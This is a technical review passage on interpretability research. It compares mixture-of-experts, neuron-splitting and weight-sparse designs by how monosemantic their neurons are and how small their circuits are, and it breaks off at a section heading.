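Yang and colleagues compared MoE-X with ordinary (dense) layers, Switch, PEER and Monet. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) designed Monet to have monosemantic experts. It combines 512 half-experts of one kind with 512 of another to make 262,144 experts per layer. The halves are input and output matrices in Monet-HD, and left and right parts of an expert in Monet-VD. The dense models had 4,096 neurons per layer, and Switch and MoE-X ran two experts with 2,048 neurons each.

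| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |
| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 | 0.215 |
| Monet-HD | 0.312 | 0.528 | 0.210 |
| Monet-VD | 0.283 | 0.482 | 0.212 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 | 0.214 |
| Dense, GEGLU | 0.255 | 0.394 | 0.209 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 | 0.216 |

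These scores can be compared with one another but not with those of the width study. MoE-X had the highest coverage and reconstruction, and a slightly lower loss than the dense GELU model.

The models have matching active parameter counts but differ in total parameters. The dense GELU model has about 42 million weights in its blocks, while Switch and MoE-X have about 143 million, all of which a computer must store. They also have 16,384 candidate neurons for the coverage score, four times as many as the dense models. The larger number of candidates alone may explain some of their advantage in coverage.

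However, more neurons don't guarantee a higher score. PEER is designed for very large numbers of neurons, yet its coverage was lower than the dense GELU model's. Yang and colleagues suspect that PEER and Monet did poorly because each expert's routing score is built from halves shared with other experts, which ties their scores together. They didn't test this explanation.

Sparse activations didn't guarantee a higher score either. The dense ReLU model scored lower than the GELU one on both measures, although ReLU had raised coverage in the sparsity study. A model using SoLU, an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret, also scored lower.

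GEGLU, which multiplies a GELU's output by a second weighted sum, had the lowest coverage. A similar gate raised the proportion of monosemantic neurons about fourfold in Abedsoltan and colleagues' networks, but the two results come from different tasks and measures. GEGLU may have scored low because a gated neuron can represent a feature with a large negative value, while the chess scores count only positive activations.

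### How much comes from the design of MoE-X

Yang and colleagues also tested the ReLU experts and the sparsity router separately. With neither, coverage was 0.424 and reconstruction was 0.734, the same as for Switch. The router alone gave 0.404 and 0.740, ReLU alone gave 0.418 and 0.829, and the two together gave 0.428 and 0.840. Nearly all the improvement was in reconstruction, and most of it came from the ReLU experts. The differences in coverage are small enough that retraining might change them.

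The numbers of active neurons show a similar pattern. With GELU experts, about 4,091 of the 4,096 neurons in the two chosen experts were nonzero, but GELU almost never outputs exactly zero, so this count is a poor measure of how many were strongly active. With ReLU and an ordinary router, about 313 were active, and the sparsity router reduced this to about 166, or 1% of the layer's 16,384 neurons.

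The training method mattered at least as much as the design. Yang and colleagues initialized MoE-X with the weights of a trained dense model rather than random weights, a method called upcycling. In a mixture that runs two of its eight experts, each expert receives only a quarter of the tokens on average, so it learns more slowly than a dense layer. Slower learning affects interpretability because, in a dense chess model, coverage kept rising after the loss had flattened, as the number of monosemantic neurons had in the toy networks.

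| Training | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| MoE-X from random weights | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X from a trained dense model | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The upcycled MoE-X benefited from the dense model's training as well as its own, so the fairest comparison is with the dense model that trained for longer. That comparison reduces MoE-X's advantage in reconstruction from 0.232 to 0.166. When MoE-X started from random weights, it scored lower on reconstruction than the longer-trained dense model. Yang and colleagues mention upcycling for MoE-X but not for Switch. If Switch started from random weights, part of the difference between MoE-X and Switch also comes from upcycling.

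*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) had already found a similar effect in image models, using a measure that doesn't depend on the best match. The method is to remove one expert at a time and record which classes of images the model then gets wrong. Ideally, the model would fail on only one class. Averaged over experts, the results moved steadily closer to this ideal as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024. With 32 experts, one handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. Having more experts to choose from can raise coverage, but it doesn't by itself improve an average like this one. The measure describes whole experts, though, and an expert that specialises in one class may still contain polysemantic neurons.

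### Language models

Yang and colleagues then trained MoE-X on web text in two sizes, based on the small and medium versions of GPT-2. They measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

| Model | Active parameters | OpenWebText | LAMBADA | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 22.83 | 32.71 | 49.89 |
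| GPT-2 small with a sparse autoencoder | – | 31.60 | 38.21 | 55.33 |
| Switch small | 180 million | 18.36 | 27.63 | 45.22 |
| MoE-X small | 180 million | 19.42 | 28.11 | 43.80 |
| GPT-2 medium | 354 million | 17.19 | 24.31 | 37.87 |
| Switch medium | 555 million | 15.43 | 20.82 | 35.41 |
| MoE-X medium | 555 million | 14.78 | 21.34 | 35.01 |

MoE-X predicted text better than GPT-2 and about as well as Switch. Unlike the chess models, the language models didn't all have the same number of active parameters. Each expert was as large as GPT-2's whole feed-forward layer, and the model ran two experts per token, so the small MoE-X used 45% more parameters per token than GPT-2. With all eight experts, it stores about 520 million parameters, more than four times as many as GPT-2 small. The comparison with Switch is fairer, and it shows that ReLU and the sparsity router reduce performance only slightly.

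To measure interpretability, Yang and colleagues had the language model Llama 3.1 70B write a short description of a neuron from 20 text passages that activated it. The same model then used the description to predict which of 200 other passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The activating passages covered all levels of activation, from weak to strong.

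They did this for 1,000 randomly chosen neurons from each model. Random selection avoids the main weakness of coverage, which is that a model can score higher just by having more neurons. The neurons of the small MoE-X scored about as well as the units of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, and those of the medium MoE-X scored higher. This is the best evidence in the study that typical neurons in a wide, sparse layer are easier to describe. However, the medium MoE-X has 555 million active parameters and GPT-2 small has 124 million, which makes the medium result less impressive.

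Many of the example neurons detect simple patterns, such as currency symbols before numbers, colons in times of day, or abbreviations with dots. One responds to words for times of day, such as "evening". A short description can predict well when such neurons activate, but the test is less informative about neurons that detect more abstract features.

MoE-X also avoids the information loss that autoencoders introduce, because the neurons being examined are part of the model itself. When Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them, perplexity on OpenWebText rose from 22.83 to 31.60, so the reconstruction lacked information that the model needed.

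Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, tested width and sparsity in the residual stream instead of the feed-forward layer. In all but the last two of 24 blocks, they kept only the 64 largest values of the block's output. They then measured the entropy of each unit's activation over the vocabulary, which is low if the unit responds mainly to a few tokens. In the early blocks, entropy was about 9.4 in an ordinary model and between 6 and 7 in the sparse models. It was lower with a stream of 2,048 units than with one of 1,024. But both streams kept 64 values, so the wider one was also sparser, with about 3% of its units active instead of 6%, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of width from that of sparsity.

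The sparse models lost more performance than MoE-X did. With a stream of 2,048, perplexity rose from 9.33 to 11.63, about the same as for an ordinary model half as wide (11.76). Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The ordinary model of half the width scored 56% despite its similar perplexity.

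## Spreading a fixed number of weights over more neurons

A mixture of experts runs only some of its neurons for each token, but a computer still has to store the weights of all of them. Another way to add neurons is to remove connections. If each neuron connects to half as many inputs and outputs, a layer can have twice as many neurons with the same number of weights.

### Wider image classifiers with no extra weights

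Wider networks usually perform better, but they also have more weights, so the improvement could come from either the width or the number of weights. Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, separated the two. They widened image classifiers while keeping the number of trainable weights the same, by setting randomly chosen weights to zero before training and holding them there throughout.

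ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has 11.7 million weights at its usual width of 64 channels. It correctly classified 68.0% of the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A sparse version with 181 channels and the same number of weights reached 70.7%. An ordinary network with 181 channels and 90.7 million weights reached 70.9%, so most of the gain from widening didn't require extra weights. Widening further to 256 channels improved the ordinary network but not the sparse one.

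Golubeva and colleagues proposed an explanation based on how an untrained network treats pairs of inputs. In a wider network, random differences between neurons average out, so its treatment of the inputs gets closer to that of an infinitely wide network. Removing connections has the opposite effect. Suppose a ReLU layer has d inputs and as many weights as w fully connected neurons. By their approximation, the best compromise is to keep a fraction

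p ≈ √(w / 4d)

of each neuron's connections. For images with 784 pixels and the weights of eight fully connected neurons, this gives p ≈ 0.05, or about 160 neurons with 5% of their connections each. In their experiment, accuracy peaked at about the predicted width. This is only a correlation, and they didn't examine what individual neurons responded to.

*Sparse-IFT* (2023) describes a similar design called Sparse Wide. The designer chooses the proportion of zero weights, and the layer uses the same number of FLOPs as the dense layer it replaces.

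### Splitting one neuron into two

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested whether extra neurons reduce superposition when the number of weights stays fixed. Their procedure, Fixed Parameter Expansion, has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary dense network for 25 passes over the data, by which time it has nearly reached its final accuracy.
2. Replace each neuron with α copies, called sub-neurons, and divide the neuron's inputs among them so that each input goes to exactly one copy. Every copy keeps the original bias and output weights.
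3. Set the smallest weights to zero until the number of nonzero weights is the same as before the split.
4. Train for another 25 passes, keeping the zeros fixed. The dense network used for comparison gets the same additional training.

With α = 2, a neuron with four inputs changes like this:

```
Before                       After

x₁ ──┐                       x₁ ──┐
x₂ ──┤                       x₂ ──┴── A ──┐
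     ├── neuron ── output                 ├── output
x₃ ──┤                       x₃ ──┐       │
x₄ ──┘                       x₄ ──┴── B ──┘
```

The original neuron has four input weights and one output weight. The two copies together have four input weights and two output weights, so step 3 removes one of the six to keep the total at five.

Leaving that removal aside, suppose that each input is 0 or 1, all four input weights are 1, and the bias is −1. The neuron has to detect two features, "x₁ and x₂" and "x₃ and x₄". Its activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1), which is 1 when only x₁ and x₂ are present, but also when only x₁ and x₃ are present, which is neither feature. After the split, A computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and B computes ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1). Each still detects its own feature, and neither responds when only x₁ and x₃ are present.

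The result depends on which inputs go to the same sub-neuron. If A receives x₁ and x₃ instead, it still responds to the wrong pair, and no sub-neuron receives both x₁ and x₂. Further training can change only the remaining weights, so it can't restore the missing connections. A network with many neurons can split each one differently, which gives every feature several chances to have its inputs kept together.

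### Why collisions fall faster than coverage

Kong and colleagues analysed this trade-off for a logical task. The inputs are true or false and belong to separate groups, called clauses. A clause is satisfied if all its inputs are true, and the network must tell whether at least one clause is satisfied. Each clause counts as one feature.

A sub-neuron covers a clause if it receives all k of the clause's inputs. If it receives a random 1/α of all the inputs, it covers a given clause with a probability of about α⁻ᵏ. A collision occurs when the same neuron covers two clauses. This requires 2k particular inputs, so its probability is about α⁻²ᵏ. There are α times as many neurons as before, and in the dense network every neuron covers every clause. The expected number of collisions therefore falls to about

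α · α⁻²ᵏ = α^−(2k−1)

of its original value. For α = 2 and clauses of four inputs, this is 1/128.

With eight neurons and eight clauses, the dense network has 8 × 28 = 224 collisions, because eight clauses form 28 pairs. The formula predicts about 1.75 collisions after the split. Exact counting for 32 inputs gives a lower number, about 0.55, because a sub-neuron with only 16 inputs rarely has all eight inputs needed for a collision.

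For coverage, only half as many inputs need to land on the same sub-neuron. If the dense network has r neurons, about r/αᵏ⁻¹ sub-neurons should cover each clause. With 41 neurons, α = 2 and k = 4, that is about five sub-neurons per clause, and the chance that at least one of eight clauses is left uncovered is below 5%.

With only eight neurons the average is about one sub-neuron per clause, so this guarantee doesn't apply. Exact counting shows that each clause has about a 43% chance that no sub-neuron receives all its inputs, so a random split of such a small network should leave three or four of the eight clauses uncovered. The number of neurons needed for the guarantee also rises quickly with α, reaching about 325 for α = 4.

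The 128-fold reduction in collisions doesn't mean that neurons become 128 times less polysemantic, because a collision only gives clauses the opportunity to share a neuron. A dense neuron that receives all the inputs can still learn to respond to a single clause, and a sub-neuron that receives three inputs from each of two clauses can confuse them without counting as a collision.

### Eight clauses and eight neurons

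Kong and colleagues trained a network with eight neurons on eight clauses of four inputs each. Half the examples satisfied a clause, so guessing would be 50% accurate. In many of the others, all but one of a clause's inputs were true. The dense network reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting each neuron in two at random raised this to 88.7%, and splitting them so that each clause's inputs stayed together raised it to 99.4%.

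All three networks have the same number of weights apart from biases. The dense one has 8 × 32 input weights and 8 output weights, or 264. The split adds eight output weights, so the procedure removes the eight smallest weights.

Kong and colleagues could see clear patterns in the dense network's weights for only four of the eight clauses. A clear pattern consists of four positive input weights, a negative bias and a positive output weight, which makes the neuron respond only when all four inputs are true. After the clause-aware split, they could see such patterns for all eight clauses.

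The clause-aware split requires knowing which inputs belong to the same feature, which nobody knows for a real network. The random split is the more realistic test, and its lower score fits the calculation that several clauses go uncovered. The example also comes from an unusually long training run of 1,000 passes, which Kong and colleagues used to make the patterns easier to see. When they put a trainable layer in front of the network and averaged ten ordinary runs, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 85.7% with random splits. Grouping the inputs gave the same accuracy.

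Eight neurons are enough for the task's eight clauses, so the dense network didn't need neurons to share features, although Kong and colleagues describe it as limited by such sharing. In their data, true inputs have values between 3 and 3.5 and false ones between 0 and 0.5. Four true inputs add up to at least 12, while three true inputs and a false one add up to at most 11. A neuron with four weights of 1 and a bias of −11 therefore responds only to its clause, and eight such neurons solve the task perfectly. Training didn't produce this solution, just as it often failed to separate the features in Jermyn and colleagues' networks. Removing connections may have helped mainly by ruling out many solutions in which neurons share features.

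With eight clauses, the relative improvement from splitting neurons shrank as the starting network got wider. With eight neurons, it grew with the number of clauses up to about 16 and then levelled off, probably because there were still too few sub-neurons to separate all the clauses. With the trainable layer in front, the gain didn't fade in this way. For 32 clauses, random splits raised accuracy from 76.6% to 84.0%.

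### What the measures of interference show

Kong and colleagues measured superposition directly by adding up the capacities of all the clauses. A clause's capacity is the fraction of a dimension it receives, calculated with Scherlis and colleagues' formula. For eight clauses, the maximum total is 8. Averaged over five runs, the total was 3.9 in the dense network, 7.0 after clause-aware splits and 6.8 after random splits. So the dense network gave each clause only about half a dimension on average, although it had one neuron per clause.

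For 32 clauses, the total rose from 7.7 to 16.9 with clause-aware splits and to 13.8 with random ones. Each clause still had only about half a dimension or less, so the clauses overlapped considerably.

They also calculated the cosine similarity between neurons' input weights, which is 1 when two weight vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For eight clauses, the average fell from 0.29 to 0.15 with clause-aware splits and to 0.17 with random ones. This is weaker evidence, because splitting lowers the average even without further training. Sub-neurons split from the same neuron have no inputs in common, so their similarity is exactly zero. Sub-neurons from different neurons share only some of their inputs. If each neuron's inputs are split randomly in half, the dot product of two such sub-neurons' weights is about a quarter of the original, and each weight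 vector is about 1/√2 as long, so their similarity is about half that of the original neurons.

Accuracy improved most where capacity rose and similarity fell most, which fits the idea that less interference improves accuracy. But all three changes follow from the same split, so the correlation can't show that one causes another.

Another test came closer to measuring what the neurons compute. For each satisfied clause, Kong and colleagues traced the connections that contributed to the network's response, then measured the proportion that served at least two clauses. This proportion was generally lower after clause-aware splits, although the difference was small in some settings. They call this evidence preliminary and don't present the procedure as a method for interpretability. They didn't ask people or language models to describe the neurons, so the study doesn't show whether the sub-neurons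 of an image classifier are easier to understand.

### Image classifiers

The image experiments tested whether splitting also helps when the features are unknown. In most of them, CLIP, an existing model trained on images and their captions, converted each image into 512 numbers, and a small classifier learned to recognise the objects from those numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. The last column shows a control in which copies of the same neuron may share inputs.

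| Neurons before splitting | Dense | Random split, separate inputs | Random split, shared inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 50.9 | 51.0 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 65.8 | 64.8 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 72.8 | 71.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| 64 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 78.1 |
| 128 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.1 |

The gain from separate inputs was 18 points with four neurons but only 0.2 with 128. At 32 neurons and α = 4, the split classifier matched a dense one with 1.2 times as many weights. Each dense neuron has 512 input and 100 output weights, so the larger dense classifier would have about 38 neurons. Quadrupling the neurons to 128 without adding weights therefore helped about as much as adding six dense neurons.

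In a classifier with 100 outputs, the split also removes many more weights. The 32 dense neurons have 19,584 weights. Splitting them gives 16,384 input weights and 12,800 output weights, so about a third must be removed to get back to the original total. The average sub-neuron keeps 153 connections, compared with 612 for a dense neuron.

The gains don't have to shrink with width if the task also gets harder. Kong and colleagues also varied the number of image categories. With 10 neurons, random splits added 0.8 points for 40 categories and 5.9 for 100. When the number of neurons grew in proportion, from 10 for 40 categories to 25 for 100, the gain stayed between about 0.8 and 2.3 points. The number of categories is only a rough substitute for the number of features, but the results suggest that the ratio of features to neurons matters more than the size of the network.

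For the image tasks, Kong and colleagues also tried to keep related inputs together by grouping inputs with similar weights. When the classifier's inputs were fixed, as with CLIP, this grouping worked no better than random splitting, so the groups probably didn't correspond to the model's real features.

Some of the largest gains from splitting came where the dense network had failed to learn at all. When a convolutional network and a classifier with four neurons learned together from raw images, the dense version scored 1.0%, which is chance for 100 categories, and the randomly split version scored 27.0%. With 128 neurons, the dense version scored 59.7% and the split one 60.0%. Grouping the inputs did help in a version that passed 512 numbers to the classifier instead of 256. With eight neurons, the grouped split scored 42.3% and the random one 14.9%, but from 16 neurons upward the two did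 about equally well. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 categories and a five-layer classifier, splitting added about one point for layers of six neurons and 0.1 for layers of 16. All these layers are much smaller than a feed-forward layer of GPT-2, which has 3,072 neurons, and Kong and colleagues didn't test transformers.

### Separate inputs and shared inputs

The control has as many sub-neurons and nonzero weights as the main procedure, so the two should do equally well if only the number of neurons matters. They did equally well with four starting neurons, but with more, the control did worse than the main procedure, and from 32 neurons upward it did worse than the dense network too. So width alone doesn't explain the gains. In the narrowest networks, though, the control produced most of the gains, for example 7 of the 8 points at eight neurons.

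Kong and colleagues conclude that separate inputs help because they reduce collisions. But their collision formula treats each sub-neuron's inputs as a fresh random draw, so sub-neurons can share inputs. This describes the control better than the main procedure, so the formula can't explain the difference between them. A simpler explanation is that the control discards more of what the dense network has learned. If two copies each draw half the inputs at random, a quarter of the original neuron's inputs reach neither copy. With separate inputs, every trained connection survives until the pruning step, which removes only the smallest weights.

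Shi and colleagues point out that the procedure changes both the architecture and the sparsity of the weights. They add that it doesn't test Elhage and colleagues' prediction that mixtures of experts should have less superposition, and that they found no direct test of that prediction.

### Why random connections failed in 2022

Jermyn and colleagues had tried to reduce the compute needed for wide layers by leaving out connections at random, but their sparse networks did worse than dense ones with the same amount of arithmetic. Several differences between the experiments could explain the opposite results.

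Kong and colleagues started from a trained network and kept its strongest connections, whereas Jermyn and colleagues fixed the connections before training. This difference may have contributed, but Golubeva and colleagues also fixed random connections before training, and their networks improved. They chose where to remove connections more carefully, taking more from larger layers. A small network for handwritten digits worked best when it kept more than 80% of the connections in its last layer, which had only ten outputs. Jermyn and colleagues made both layers sparse. Leaving the last layer intact would have left them few weights to remove, because that layer held eight-ninths of the total.

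The features are also spread differently over the inputs. A clause in the logical task involves only 4 of 32 inputs, so a neuron with half the inputs can still receive all 4. In the toy network of 2022, every feature was spread over all 64 inputs, so a neuron that lost some inputs received a noisier signal. This can't be the only reason, because CLIP probably spreads its features over many numbers too, and splitting helped there. Noise may matter less in a classifier, which only has to give the right category the highest score, than in the toy network, which had to output the strengths of 512 features accurately.

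The most likely reason is that the 2022 experiment was meant for layers with plenty of neurons. Jermyn and colleagues wanted to make it practical to have more neurons than features, but once a dense network has that many neurons, widening it further hardly reduces its loss, so the extra neurons do little to make up for the lost connections. Similarly, on CIFAR-100, random connections with shared inputs helped when neurons were scarce and hurt when they were plentiful.

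A more direct comparison would be to train the decoder with 512 neurons, split each neuron into two with separate inputs, continue training, and count the monosemantic neurons with the 2022 score. Neither study did this, so it is unknown whether splitting produces neurons that respond to only one feature when features are spread over all the inputs.

### When fewer connections save time

Even with the same number of nonzero weights, a layer with α times as many neurons takes α times the memory and arithmetic if the computer stores the zeros like any other weights and multiplies by them. Golubeva and colleagues got no savings from sparsity with the hardware and software of 2020. The activations take α times as much memory however the weights are stored.

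A computer can skip the zeros if it stores only the other weights and their positions. This is most useful when a language model generates text for a few users at a time, because reading the weights from memory then takes much of the time. But the positions take up space, and decoding them takes work. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when about half the weights are zero in an irregular pattern, earlier programs for graphics processors were slower than ordinary dense multiplication. The paper's program was the first to beat dense multiplication on processors with high-bandwidth memory, such as Nvidia's H100. It was tested with batches of 16 and 32.

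Hardware can exploit zero weights more easily when they follow a regular pattern. Recent Nvidia processors can nearly double their throughput with 2:4 sparsity, in which two of every four consecutive weights are zero. Kong and colleagues adapted their procedure to this pattern by splitting each neuron into two sub-neurons and giving each one two of every four inputs. When they started from eight neurons, this version reached 61.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 61.9% for irregular splits and 53.9% for the dense network.

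*SlideSparse* (2026) reports speeds for 2:4 sparsity on an Nvidia A100, with 8-bit numbers and matrices of the sizes used in Llama 3.2 1B. Multiplying by a sparse matrix was 1.16 times as fast as multiplying by a dense one of the same size for the smallest batches, and 1.88 times as fast for the largest. A split layer is twice as wide as the layer it replaces, so if doubling the width doubles the time for dense multiplication, the split layer takes about 1.72 times as long as the original for the smallest batches (2/1.16) and 1.06 times as long for the largest (2/1.88). For α = 4, three-quarters of the weights are zero, but 2:4 hardware skips only half, so the extra neurons would add more time.

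## Transformers with almost all weights set to zero

Kong and colleagues gave up connections to gain neurons, but only in small image classifiers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar trade in language models and went much further. In their sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero.

A neuron that can read only a few numbers, or channels, from the residual stream can't easily detect a feature that is spread over hundreds of them. Training therefore favours models that store a feature in one or a few channels, which makes single channels more likely to be meaningful than in an ordinary transformer. In the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that sparse weights also rule out interference weights, which connect unrelated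 features only because those features overlap.

### How the training works

The models closely resemble GPT-2. Most have 8 blocks and a residual stream of 2,048 channels, and they learn to predict Python code that versions of GPT-4 generated. Each training step has two parts:

1. AdamW, a variant of the Adam training method, updates every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each matrix, the program keeps the weights that are furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.

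A connection set to zero in one training step can return in a later one if its update is larger than the smallest surviving weight. Training therefore determines which connections remain, whereas Jermyn and colleagues fixed theirs at random before training. The constraint also applies to biases and the vectors that represent each token.

Training works badly when it starts with so few nonzero weights, so the program starts with a dense model and steadily lowers the fraction of nonzero weights over the first half of training. Gao and colleagues extended this to 80% of training for the largest and sparsest models. They also kept at least four nonzero weights for each neuron, to reduce the number of neurons that never become active, and required three-quarters of the activations at each point to be zero.

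This method can widen a model without adding nonzero weights. Suppose each neuron has 2,048 possible inputs and 1 in 100 weights is nonzero, or about 20 per neuron. Doubling both the residual stream and the number of neurons makes the weight matrix four times as large. To keep the number of nonzero weights constant, only 1 in 400 can be nonzero, which leaves each neuron with about 10 inputs.

The wider model can do everything the narrower one could, because it can leave the new neurons and channels unused. It also has more places to put each connection. The positions of the nonzero weights carry information as well as their values, whereas in a dense network only the values can. Recording those positions takes roughly L₀ log N bits, where L₀ is the number of nonzero weights and N is the total number of weights, so making N ten times larger adds about 3.3 bits per nonzero weight.

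### Counting the edges of a circuit

Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by how small a part of the model can do a simple task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string and continue with `.add` or `+=` accordingly.

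They count the nodes and edges in a circuit. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

To find a circuit, they attach a switch to every node and train the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. A node that is switched off always outputs its average activation over the training data. They look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The model's score is the geometric mean of the circuits' edge counts over the 20 tasks, which keeps a few large circuits from dominating.

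A sparse model has an advantage on this measure by construction. In a circuit of ten neurons and the ten channels they read from, a dense model has 100 edges, while a sparse model in which each neuron reads from two channels has 20. The sparse circuit is easier to follow, but the lower count doesn't mean that fewer neurons take part or that each one represents a single feature.

### How a model closes a string

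The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. The token `("` activates one channel of the residual stream, and `('` activates another.
2. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer read these channels and write to two new ones. Channel 985 is positive for either kind of quotation mark. Channel 460 is positive for a double one and negative for a single one.
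3. A later attention layer finds the opening mark. Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies values mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. Here the query is constant, the key comes from channel 985 and the value from channel 460.
4. The layer writes the copied value to channel 83 at the current token. A positive value makes the model predict a double quotation mark, and a negative value a single one.

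If the text begins with `("hello`, channels 985 and 460 are both positive at the opening quotation mark. The attention layer ignores "hello" and copies the positive value, so the model closes the string with a double quotation mark.

The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could find this circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task. Across the whole training distribution, channel 83 was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, this would count as two features sharing a dimension in opposite directions. The sharing does little harm here, because text is rarely inside both kinds of string at once.

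Gao and colleagues chose this example for its simplicity, spent about a day on it, and removed some unnecessary nodes by hand. A second circuit, which decides whether to close one list or two nested ones, was harder to isolate. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task.

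The explanation predicted two mistakes. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close two lists when only one is open. A very long nested list should lower the average and make the model close only one list when two are open. The sparse model made both mistakes, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. These predictions are better evidence than the small number of edges, because they concern inputs that Gao and colleagues had not used to find the circuit.

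### More width with the same number of nonzero weights

For a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on ordinary text, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges. The difference was similar whether Gao and colleagues required rough or very accurate circuits. When they instead disabled the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the sparse model alone, the model did much worse on the task. By these tests, the circuits were both sufficient and necessary.

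They then varied width and sparsity separately, using models with between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. With a fixed number of nonzero weights, wider models had smaller circuits and lower loss. Most average circuit sizes were between about 500 and 4,000 edges, so the 9-edge circuit is far from typical.

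This is one of the clearest benefits of width in any experiment on language models, but it doesn't show which kind of width matters. Gao and colleagues kept the number of blocks fixed and widened the whole model, including the residual stream, whereas Yang and colleagues widened only the feed-forward layers of their chess models. A wider residual stream gives neurons less crowded inputs, and crowded inputs limited the number of monosemantic neurons in Jermyn and colleagues' toy network. The extra neurons and the wider stream may each explain part of the improvement.

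At a fixed width, training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so the better model was not easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues also tested whether they could replace each node's activation with one of two values, "on" or "off", which would make the node simpler to explain. This tended to work more often in wider models. At a fixed width, it also worked more often with more nonzero weights, even though more nonzero weights made the circuits larger.

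Some nodes remain polysemantic. The models still spread a concept over several nodes that also do other things, especially in harder tasks, although much less than dense models do. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may be useful to a model. Alternatively, they conjecture that their models are still too narrow, and that increasing the width from thousands to millions, closer to that of sparse autoencoders, might remove the remaining polysemanticity.

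Their current method couldn't test this conjecture. A matrix connecting a million channels to a million neurons has a trillion possible weights. Training with Adam takes 16 bytes per weight, so this one matrix would take up 16 terabytes of memory, even if nearly all the weights are zero.

Gao and colleagues didn't systematically measure how easy randomly chosen neurons are to describe. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did so for a small language model with sparse activations instead of sparse weights. Their test resembled the one Yang and colleagues used for MoE-X, and guessing scores 0.5. Sparsity raised the average score more than width did. Widening an ordinary model from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer raised it from 0.565 to 0.667, and allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons to be active at once raised it to 0.866.

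### Circuits that the full model may not use

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer models on simple stories and repeated the comparison on three language tasks. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, so sparse models had no automatic advantage from having fewer edges. All three sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks. On the third, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. However, a pruned circuit can perform a task differently from the model it came from.

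Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods", the correct next word was "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The model had never learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Switching off nodes can therefore create an ability that the full model doesn't have.

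Circuits for sensible tasks could be misleading too. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person also gave the right answer. The full model was right 81% of the time when the genders matched, so it can't have relied on this shortcut. But many of the pruned circuits did rely on it, and they were nearly always wrong when the genders matched. Some nodes also responded to different things before and after pruning.

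Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not sparse training itself. Drori's replication switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activations. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori suggests they may be less faithful. Gao and colleagues also checked that disabling a circuit harms the full model, which provides some protection against unfaithful circuits. They acknowledge that neither test is strict enough to establish that a circuit is how the model does the task.

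Comparisons between circuits also depend on the procedure. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in short logical proofs, with between 0% and 90% of the weights set to zero. Circuits from a dense model and a 75% sparse one seemed to share most of their attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally ranked heads, but the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. The sixteenfold difference in size doesn't depend on overlap between circuits, but it does depend on which circuits the pruning method finds.

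### Explaining one weight at a time

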